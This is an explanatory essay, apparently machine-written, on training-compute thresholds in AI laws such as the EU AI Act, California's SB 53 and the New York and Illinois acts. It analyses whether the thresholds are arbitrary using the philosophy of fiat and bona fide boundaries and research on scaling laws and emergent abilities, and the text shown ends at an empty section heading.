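# Fiat thresholds in AI law: can arbitrary training-compute cutoffs be justified, and how should they be revised?

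## Training compute and the laws that use it as a trigger

A compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model once training the model takes more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since the start of 2024. A 2023 United States executive order contained two more, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The threshold is usually 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for how much harm a model could do because they have no direct measure of it.

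The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train to publish a report on the model when releasing it and to notify a state office of certain serious incidents. A developer whose model took slightly fewer operations has neither duty, even though that model may be indistinguishable in use from one slightly above the threshold, with the same skills and the same potential for misuse. Nobody has found that anything particular happens to a model when its training passes 10^26 operations. This raises the questions of whether a law may still treat developers on either side of the threshold differently and, if so, how lawmakers should choose the number and when they should change it.

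### What training compute counts

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets these values. The developer feeds the model text cut into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the model predicts the next token. A training algorithm then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the parameters have settled at values that predict well. Developers usually then train the model further, on narrower data (fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful answers (reinforcement learning).

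Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. A FLOP is one such operation on floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

The abbreviation causes some confusion because engineers rate chips in FLOP per second, which is a speed, while the law counts total operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 operations per second reaches 10^25 operations in about eleven and a half days and 10^26 in about 116 days. A cluster half as fast takes twice as long to reach the same totals.

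For language models there is a simple estimate of that total:

C ≈ 6ND

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To produce its prediction, the model multiplies a signal by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out the corrections takes about four more, because the algorithm has to calculate both how the error depends on the parameter and how it depends on the signal. The estimate ignores some smaller terms, and for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only the active ones.

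Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 6.3×10^24 operations, which is below both the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6×10^25 operations, more than three times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about this size whose weights anyone can download, is on the article's list of models trained with 10^25 operations or more.

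By the 6ND formula, training a model with 1.110 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.99×10^25 operations, and training one with 1.112 trillion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 1.0008×10^26. The larger model has about 0.2 percent more parameters, but only that model brings its developer under California's SB 53. The formula is too rough to establish which side of the threshold either model is on, so a developer this close to it would have to count operations from its own training records.

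Most developers are much further from the threshold, and the estimate helps them plan. They choose N and D before training starts, so they can predict C while drawing up the budget. SB 53 depends on this because it covers a person who has only begun to train a model, if they intend to use enough compute to cross the threshold.

Training compute does not include inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European threshold with the one in the revoked American order and found that neither attaches any duty to inference.

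### The laws as they stand in December 2026

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern advanced AI. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are also used outside AI. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues acknowledge that all such rules are imperfect because they impose a discrete cutoff on risks that mostly vary continuously.

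The EU's AI Act uses a training-compute threshold for general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's text, a model trained with more than 10^25 cumulative operations "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", which make it a model with systemic risk. The provider can contest that presumption, but while it stands, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

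President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It directed federal agencies to collect reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

The three state laws all concern "frontier models", which they define as foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. In ordinary speech, the term means the most capable models of the day. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The web version of the Illinois act has lost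 a superscript and prints the number as 1026, but there is little doubt that the legislators meant 10^26, because the rest of the sentence matches California's word for word.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Presumption of systemic risk: evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
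| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 | Report training activities, safety-test results and protective measures to the federal government |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a risk framework |
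| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must also file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with risk frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |

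"Large" here means annual revenue above $500 million, a second threshold on top of the first.

Only the European and Californian rules therefore bind anyone yet. Both are recent, and the Californian duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments moved the law much closer to California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July.

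### How heavy the duties are

A threshold can catch a harmless model, whose developer then bears a needless duty, or miss a dangerous one. How serious either error is depends on the duty. If developers above the threshold only have to file a form, a misplaced threshold wastes some staff time or deprives the state of some useful information. If they have to stop work until an official gives permission, a misplaced threshold can keep a useful product off the market. Missing a dangerous model is also worse under a permission requirement, which, if it works, would have prevented more harm than a form. Legislators therefore need stronger reasons for where they set a threshold when the duty it triggers is heavier.

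California's duties are relatively light. With each new model, every frontier developer must publish a report that gives the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers commonly publish most of this anyway, and they can comply by including it in the technical document that accompanies a release. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise the assessments they made for each new model. SB 53 doesn't list required tests, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, including any testing it commits to there, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

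The revoked executive order was also mostly a reporting rule. The regulation that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to carry it out would have required developers to tell the government about current and planned training, the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave) and the steps they had taken to meet safety objectives.

Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as the significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. This is narrower than the "safety audits of frontier AI models" described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and a developer that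 faithfully followed a weak framework could presumably pass.

In the EU, testing is a separate duty, and the sanctions are much larger. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 percent is €300 million. In New York and Illinois, the maximum civil penalty for breaking the safety duties is $3 million per violation, and that maximum applies only from the second violation on. The Commission's powers cover all the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but more of those rules apply to providers of models above 10^25.

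None of these laws requires a licence, though provisions in New York and Illinois resemble licensing in form. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of a share of the supervising office's costs. The Illinois act contains nearly the same sentence. But the statement covers the company's name, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. Neither act lets officials reject a filing because of what the model can do, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges. Both provisions are therefore registration requirements, and turning them into licensing requirements would take an amendment, though perhaps a short one. Under the European rules, a provider may release a model without prior approval, at the risk of the Commission stepping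 in.

Some proposals in the United States would also use training compute to trigger licensing. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King under which developers above a threshold would need a licence before deployment. Another proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would require developers of lower-compute models to register and run benchmark tests, and developers of higher-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. Some proposals would ban all training above a compute ceiling, with narrow exceptions such as an international research consortium. A threshold for licensing or a ban would need far stronger justification than the one in SB 53.

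John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. His argument is about duties, but it also supports the thresholds, since a rough cutoff is tolerable when it triggers only light duties. It supports the EU's threshold least, because the EU has the lowest general threshold of the five rules and attaches the heaviest duties to it.

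### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Both thresholds were set relative to the largest training runs then known. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, dates the European threshold to 2023, when it was roughly at the level of the leading models and covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The American threshold, 10^26 operations, was just above that level. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that this is about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and no known model exceeded it when the article was written.

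The two numbers differ because they serve different aims. Some early proposals would have regulated the strongest existing models. Others would have set the threshold above the compute used for any deployed system, usually at 10^26 or 10^27, so that the rules would apply to the next generation of models but not the current one. Lawmakers can set either kind of threshold if they know how much compute the leading developers are using, even if they don't know how much makes a model dangerous.

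The threshold for biological models was set lower for a different reason. Specialised scientific models need far less compute than general ones, so a threshold of 10^26 would never cover them. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute by the standard of large language models. The 10^23 threshold was limited to biology because applying it to all models would have covered many of them. Two models had passed that level in 2017, and more than 200 had done so by the time of the article.

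California's legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53 that the law is meant to keep up with the frontier of AI research while sparing smaller companies behind it. It acknowledged that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

A threshold chosen for its distance from the frontier goes out of date as the frontier moves. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, training compute would grow fivefold, the gap between GPT-4 and 10^26, in little more than a year, and tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about a year and a half. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, far more than the handful at the frontier in 2023.

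The three state laws that use 10^26 all took the number from the same source, so together they provide little more evidence that it is the right threshold than one of them would alone. It appeared in the 2023 executive order, then in SB 1047, a California bill that combined it with a training cost above $100 million and that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and then in California's SB 53. New York and Illinois copied it from SB 53, along with most of the surrounding text. The shared definition does help developers, who can apply it in all three states.

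## Fiat boundaries and bona fide boundaries

Legislators set the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds by reference to the largest models of the day, so the thresholds are more like the border of Wyoming than a coastline. In the 1990s the philosopher Barry Smith, working partly with fellow philosopher Achille Varzi, developed the distinction between fiat boundaries, like Wyoming's border, and bona fide boundaries, like a coastline. These terms help clarify the charge that a compute threshold is arbitrary, because "arbitrary" covers several complaints that need different answers.

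### Coastlines, state borders and a uniform ball

In 1784 Thomas Jefferson drew a map that divided the land between the Atlantic colonies and the Mississippi River into 14 squares. He misplaced the Great Lakes, yet the borders of the states later formed there largely follow his lines. *On Drawing Lines on a Map* (Smith, 1995) opens with this episode to show that a person with enough authority can create something, in this case a state, by drawing a line.

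Smith distinguishes bona fide boundaries from fiat boundaries. A bona fide boundary follows a real discontinuity, such as a change of material, and would exist without any human decision. Examples include coastlines, riverbanks and the surface of a person's skin. A fiat boundary exists because people drew it where there is no such discontinuity. The border between Wyoming and Nebraska, for example, has the same grass on both sides. Property lines and the edges of electoral districts are usually fiat boundaries too. The equator is also a fiat boundary, although geometry determines its location.

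In *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries*, Smith and Varzi (1997) imagine a ball of perfectly uniform matter, with no cracks and no changes of texture or electric charge, so nothing inside it separates one part from another. A person can still speak of its upper and lower halves and correctly say, for instance, that they have the same volume. The plane between the halves is a fiat boundary. Cutting the ball in two would not expose a surface that already existed inside it. Smith and Varzi compare the cut to a drop of oil that stretches, thins in the middle and splits into two drops, as its single outer surface changes shape until there are two.

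A fiat object is one whose boundary was drawn, in whole or in part, by people. Wyoming is one. The North Sea is another, because people drew its edge towards the Atlantic, although its shores are bona fide boundaries. Drawing a boundary does not change what lies inside it. Smith and Varzi quote the logician Gottlob Frege, who observed that choosing which water to count as part of the North Sea does not make the sea any less objective. Once people have settled where it ends, its depth and temperature are matters of fact.

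Fiat objects can also consist of scattered pieces. Polynesia is a set of islands, each with its own shore, that people have grouped under one name. The Polish nobility is a set of people grouped in the same way.

### Where a compute threshold fits

Smith also draws distinctions that are independent of the one between fiat and bona fide boundaries. For example, Malta's coast and the borders of imperial China are both long-lasting, but only the coast is bona fide.

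| Distinction | Example of the first kind | Example of the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp or indeterminate | A property line | The edge between a hill and a valley |
| Complete or incomplete | The border of Wyoming, which closes on itself | The borders of Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which no treaty has fixed across most of Lake Constance |
| Enduring or transient | The borders of imperial China | The edge of a person's field of view, which shifts with every turn of the head |
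| Symmetrical or asymmetrical | The line between France and Germany, where each country has a border | The western border of East Germany, where West Germany established no border of its own |

A compute threshold is crisp. A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations falls outside the American state laws, and one more operation would bring it inside. Smith thinks legal borders have to be this thin, since people would otherwise quarrel over the land the border occupied. A crisp definition can still be hard to apply. Many border disputes start when a commission tries to match the words of a treaty to the landscape, and deciding which operations count toward a model's total is a similar task.

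A complete boundary is easier to draw on a scale than on a map, because a single point divides a scale in two, while a border on a map has to run all the way around a territory. A compute threshold is such a point, and it gives the legal category of frontier models one precise boundary. But the category also has an indeterminate boundary, since the state laws cover only foundation models and their definition leaves unclear how broad a model's training data must be. This hardly matters for a system like ChatGPT, but it could determine whether the laws cover a very large model trained only on weather records.

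Compute thresholds endure until somebody with authority removes them. President Biden's 10^26 threshold lasted about fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. The revocation ended the duties without changing the models.

The state thresholds are also asymmetrical, because each statute creates a category of frontier models above the line but no matching category below it. In Europe, the category of general-purpose models includes models on both sides of the 10^25 line, just as the United States includes land on both sides of the border between Texas and Oklahoma.

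California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, but they have three separate thresholds. Smith makes the same point about Hamburg, which is both a city and a state of the German federation. The two have identical borders today, but their borders could differ, as those of the city and state of Bremen do. Likewise, New York's legislature could change its threshold without changing California's.

### From a map to a count of operations

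A theory of spatial boundaries must be extended before it can apply to training a model, which takes place over time, or to compute, which is a count of operations. *The Formal Ontology of Boundaries* (Smith and Varzi) extends the distinction between fiat and bona fide boundaries to processes. When a liquid cools, the moment it begins to solidify is a bona fide boundary within the process. The moment that separates the fourth minute of a race from the fifth is a fiat boundary, because nothing about the running changes there. *Drawing Boundaries* (Smith 2019) also extends the distinction to scales of quality such as colour. The spectrum runs continuously from red to violet, and speakers of a language divide it by deciding where orange stops and yellow starts.

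A training run is a process in this sense. Each operation is a physical event in the circuits of a chip, and it happens whether or not a law regulates it. The running total is real too. If one model took 3×10^25 operations and another took 2×10^26, the second took more, even if there were no AI laws. Even the fact that a run has passed 10^26 does not depend on a statute. Smith similarly points out that the part of a mountain more than 500 feet above sea level is there even if nobody has drawn a contour map.

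People chose 10^26 operations over all the other possible levels. The operation that takes a training run past 10^26 is the same kind of multiplication or addition as the one before it. The number looks special only because people count in tens. Computers work in binary, where the nearest round numbers are 2^86, or about 7.7×10^25, and 2^87, or about 1.5×10^26. If legislators counted in binary, they would probably have drawn the line somewhere else.

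Crossing a compute threshold also does nothing to the model. Piras (2020), in *Fiat boundaries*, treats this lack of causal effect as one mark of a fiat boundary. A table's surface takes part in cause and effect, since scratching it scratches the table, but a border on open ground has effects only through the people who enforce it. Smith describes the legal shoreline that some jurisdictions fix at the average low tide, which nobody can see or trip over, and adds that "if you cross it, you will be fined."

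One part of the theory of fiat boundaries does not apply to compute thresholds. Philosophers have long asked which state owns the points on the Mason–Dixon line between Maryland and Pennsylvania. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) explains that there cannot be a last point of Maryland next to a first point of Pennsylvania, because between any two points on a continuous line there are always more. Smith and Varzi answer that each state has its own border and that the two borders occupy the same place. The puzzle does not arise for training compute because operations come in whole numbers. The last total outside the state laws is 10^26 and the first total inside is 10^26 + 1. The step between those totals is the same size as the step between any other two neighbouring totals, so it gives no reason to put the line there.

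The statutory category of frontier models is therefore a scattered fiat object, like the Polish nobility. Each model is a set of parameters that would exist without the law, and legislators created only the grouping. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* identifies Grok 3 as the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. It met California's definition of a frontier model when SB 53 took effect the following January, although none of its parameters had changed.

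### Three claims behind the word "arbitrary"

Opponents of compute thresholds have called them arbitrary from early on. ABC News, in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, reported the charge when California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, and quoted the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who wondered whether a model of that size might be what it takes to cure cancer. Someone who makes the charge could mean any of three things:

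1. No discontinuity lies at the line.
2. No reason favours this number over its neighbours.
3. No reason favours this quantity over others that a law could use.

The other two claims do not follow from the missing discontinuity, though people often assume they do. A fiat boundary can be sensible or foolish, depending on what people want it for. The North Sea has no natural edge on its Atlantic side, but Smith points out that sailors and merchants had good reasons to mark it off, among them harbours, climate and trade. They had no comparable reason to name a "Middle Sea" stretching between Bermuda, the Azores and the Swedish island of Gotland.

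Speed limits show how precisely such reasons can set a boundary. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, grant that there is "something inherently arbitrary" about a limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66, because driving does not change in kind between the two. A highway authority could easily justify choosing 65 over 130, but would struggle to justify choosing it over 66.

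Similarly, there is reason to choose 10^26 over distant alternatives, but almost no reason to choose it over numbers close to it. If the aim was to cover the next generation of models and leave out those already in use, 10^24 would have been too low and 10^26 was reasonable, but 1.1×10^26 would have worked equally well. The only reasons to prefer exactly 10^26 are that it is easy to write and remember and, more recently, that other states already use it.

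The reasons for choosing a number can also stop applying as the frontier moves. Maldonado cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group, that roughly 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Whether there is a discontinuity at 10^26 would not have changed in the meantime.

Regulators need to justify the quantity they limit separately from the cutoff they choose. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so faster crashes do more damage. It therefore makes sense to limit speed, even though danger does not jump at 65 miles per hour. Whether it makes as much sense to limit training compute depends on how closely compute tracks danger and how well regulators can measure the alternatives. Bommasani and colleagues describe a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure in practice.

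Maldonado disputes this choice. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a query, which a count of training operations misses, and two models with identical capabilities may fall under different rules. Horowitz's remark about cancer is best read as also an objection to the quantity, since a large training run may make a model useful without making it dangerous. Changing the cutoff while still measuring training compute would not address either objection.

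A law can follow a real discontinuity and still use the wrong quantity. Suppose a chemical is equally poisonous as a liquid and as a solid, and a legislature restricts its sale only below its freezing point. The rule would be absurd even though the freezing point is a bona fide boundary. Similarly, a sharp jump somewhere on the compute scale would justify a threshold there only if the jump were in something relevant to the law's purpose.

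### Rivers, fences and mountains

Some boundaries, such as the many borders that follow rivers, are hard to classify as either fiat or bona fide. Smith treats the borders of Indiana and Pennsylvania as mixtures, with bona fide stretches along water and fiat stretches across land. Under Piras's stricter test, a border that follows a natural feature is still fiat if people could have put it elsewhere.

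On either view, the river does not determine where the border runs. Negotiators can put the border down the middle, give the whole river to one side or share the water. Germany and Luxembourg have shared the rivers between them since an agreement of 1816. Switzerland holds that the border runs through the middle of Lake Constance, while Austria and Germany hold that all the states on its shores own the lake in common.

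If researchers found a jump in capability at some amount of compute, lawmakers could write that number into the statute, or they could refer to the jump itself and let the legal line move whenever better training methods moved the jump. Part of the border between Italy and Austria works in the second way. It follows the Alpine watershed, which, according to Piras, shifts by a few metres a year as the glaciers shrink. The EU's AI Act combines both methods, though its moving part is tied to the most advanced models of the day rather than to a jump. As Maldonado notes, the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities depends on those models, so it changes as they do, while the 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission amends it.

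States put up posts, watchtowers and barbed wire along their borders. In 1995 Smith wrote that such markers tend to turn a fiat boundary into something more real. But Smith and Varzi later wrote that this is "not a process of transformation." In their view, the fence is a new physical object that stands where the fiat boundary runs, and the fiat boundary does not change.

The later view is more useful for compute thresholds, because a law can create a real difference at the line it draws. In a few years, models above 10^26 may be better documented than models below it because of the reporting and audit duties, and some developers may stop a training run early to stay under the threshold. A plot of all models by training compute could then show a real break at 10^26. That break would not be evidence that legislators had found the right place, because the law itself would have produced it.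 If they had chosen 2×10^26, the break would presumably have appeared there.

Mountains pose the opposite problem, because they are plainly real but nobody can find their edges. Smith, drawing on work with the geographer David Mark, asks where the base of Mont Blanc lies on its French and Italian sides. The summit is obvious and has a measured height, but the ground around the foot levels out gradually. *Vagueness in Geography* (Varzi, 2001) argues that there are no vague mountains, only many overlapping pieces of land with exact boundaries, and that speakers have never settled which of them "Everest" refers to.

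For most purposes, people never need to decide exactly where a vague boundary lies. When money or liability depends on the answer, the legal system adds a rule to make the boundary precise, as Smith observes. Wetlands and the moment of death are two examples. Such a rule picks one boundary from a range of acceptable ones. Another choice within that range would also be acceptable, but a rule that put the foot of Mont Blanc in Paris would be plainly wrong.

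"Dangerous AI model" is vague in much the same way. Some models clearly could not help anyone cause a catastrophe, and others may exist that clearly could, with no exact point of transition between them. The difference can still be real, as it is between a mountain and a plain. But the comparison only partly supports a compute threshold. A surveyor who defines a mountain by a contour line is using height, which is part of what makes something a mountain. Training compute is only a proxy for danger, so a precise compute threshold could still sort models badly by danger.

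### Varzi's doubt about natural boundaries

Varzi later came to think that there are no bona fide boundaries at all. His argument in *Realism in the Desert* (Varzi, 2014) begins with Lake Maggiore, in northern Italy. From an aeroplane, its shoreline looks like a sharp natural line, unlike the invisible border between Piedmont and Lombardy that crosses the water. From the ground, the shoreline is a jumble of boardwalks, stones, cement blocks and marshy patches, and a person has to decide what to count as the edge. An apple seen closely enough is a swarm of particles with no surface. It is also unclear where the human body ends, for example whether a piece of apple in someone's mouth is already part of them.

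Varzi applies the argument even to chemistry. Chemists treat ordinary hydrogen, deuterium and tritium as forms of one element because of the interests that guided their theories, and they could have classed them as separate elements. On this view, the world contains so many discontinuities that people must decide which of them count.

That last point applies to training runs. Developers change settings on a schedule, save copies of the model at intervals and restart after hardware failures, so a run is full of small breaks, none of which matters for public safety. The claim that no discontinuity lies at 10^26 therefore has to mean that nothing a legislator should care about changes abruptly there.

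Smith grants that the surfaces people assign to organisms when they measure them are fiat boundaries, because the actual edge is a cloud of moving particles. But he denies that this makes the organisms themselves fiat objects. Nobody can say exactly where the Earth stops, but it is still a separate thing that exists independently of human minds. He also argues that people could not draw fiat boundaries without real landmarks to guide them, as the reports of boundary commissions show.

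Even if Varzi is right that people drew all the lines, much of what matters for law would survive. A person is either inside Wyoming or outside it, and someone who drives above the speed limit has broken the law, even though people chose the limit. Some conventions are also better than others. Varzi compares them to railway timetables, which planners invent but do not draw up at random, and which they replace when the trains run badly. He concludes that people have a duty to revise a law that fails, since they cannot blame nature for a line they drew themselves.

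The contrast between a coastline and the border of Wyoming would also remain, as a difference of degree. Skin may lack a perfectly thin surface, but living tissue gives way to air within a very short distance, and no comparable change occurs at the Wyoming border. To have a natural place for a threshold, a legislature needs only a range of compute, narrow enough to be useful, over which some dangerous ability rises much faster than elsewhere. If researchers found such a range, lawmakers could put a threshold inside it even if physical objects such as apples have no perfectly sharp surfaces.

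## Whether AI capability jumps at any amount of compute

Researchers have most closely studied how training compute affects next-token prediction, and they have found no jump in that ability. It is harder to tell whether abilities that matter more to lawmakers, such as computer hacking, improve suddenly. Scores on some tests have risen sharply from one model to the next, but researchers disagree about how much of the suddenness comes from the models and how much from the tests.

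### Prediction error falls smoothly

Researchers usually measure prediction error by cross-entropy loss. They run the model on a text, take the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the results over all the tokens. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss falls as a power of compute, a regularity they called a scaling law:

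L ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and C₀ is a constant, about 2.7×10^28 operations for their data. The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. The cut is the same from 10^18 to 10^19 operations as from 10^20 to 10^21, so no point on the curve stands out. If the law held up to 10^26 operations, a model with 1.112 trillion parameters, just above the American threshold, would have a loss about 0.009 percent lower than one with 1.110 trillion parameters, just below it.

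Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters to find out how best to divide a given amount of compute. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text can't always be guessed. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. When compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, the second and third terms shrink at the same rate, and the loss above E falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). That curve is smooth too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, found that the published constants described the reconstructed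 data poorly. But the dispute is about the curve's slope, and changing the slope would not put a step in the curve.

Both teams worked far below the legal thresholds, so the smooth curve is an extrapolation at the amounts of compute where the law applies. By the 6ND estimate, the largest of the 2020 models took around 10^21 operations to train. The 2022 team tested its conclusions on a model called Chinchilla, which took about 5.8×10^23, a seventeenth of the European threshold. A comparable experiment around 10^26 would require training many models at that scale, which would be extremely expensive.

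Supporters of compute thresholds also depend on a link between loss and capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as an initial filter partly because more compute means lower loss, which tends to go with greater capability. Even if that tendency holds, a particular ability could stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly as compute increases.

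### Scores that rose suddenly

The best-known evidence for jumps comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In a typical case they collected from published tests, models performed no better than guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then the next larger model did much better.

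| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition improves when the model writes out its working | LaMDA | 8.9×10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3×10^22 |
| Maths word problems improve when the model reasons step by step | LaMDA | 1.3×10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 3.1×10^23 |
| Answering truthfully where many people hold a false belief (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0×10^23 |
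| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5×10^24 |

Forecasts can go badly wrong, as in the last case. GPT-3's developers at OpenAI found that their largest model could not do the word-meaning task and suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later did the task with much the same design and more compute.

These figures span a factor of about 28,000 and do not cluster around any amount of compute that a law could use. All of them are below 10^25 operations, but PaLM was the largest model in the comparison, so they are not evidence about what happens with more compute. The figures are also imprecise, because developers usually train only a few sizes of each model and the table gives the compute of the first one that succeeded. For example, one version of PaLM was trained with about 3×10^23 operations and another with 2.5×10^24, and its score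 on the word-meaning task could have risen steadily across that eightfold gap.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers another explanation. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer is 20 tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^20.

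| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |

Accuracy per token rises and the average number of errors falls in equal steps, but the all-or-nothing score barely moves at first and then triples twice. At an accuracy of 0.65, the model would get about one answer in 5,500 completely right, so it would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions, and the researchers would conclude that the model lacked the ability.

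Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but their tests supported the prediction. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scored on exact answers, the models appeared to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they counted the wrong digits in the same outputs, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact answers.

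They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests and the source of many of Wei and colleagues' examples. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give either full credit or none. Finally, they produced apparent emergent abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

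Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, since some of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Multiple-choice scoring can hide progress too, because a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right option from 10 to 24 percent if another option still has a higher probability. This weakens the objection about classification tasks, but the p^20 calculation still cannot explain all the jumps.

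### Jumps that survive a change of score

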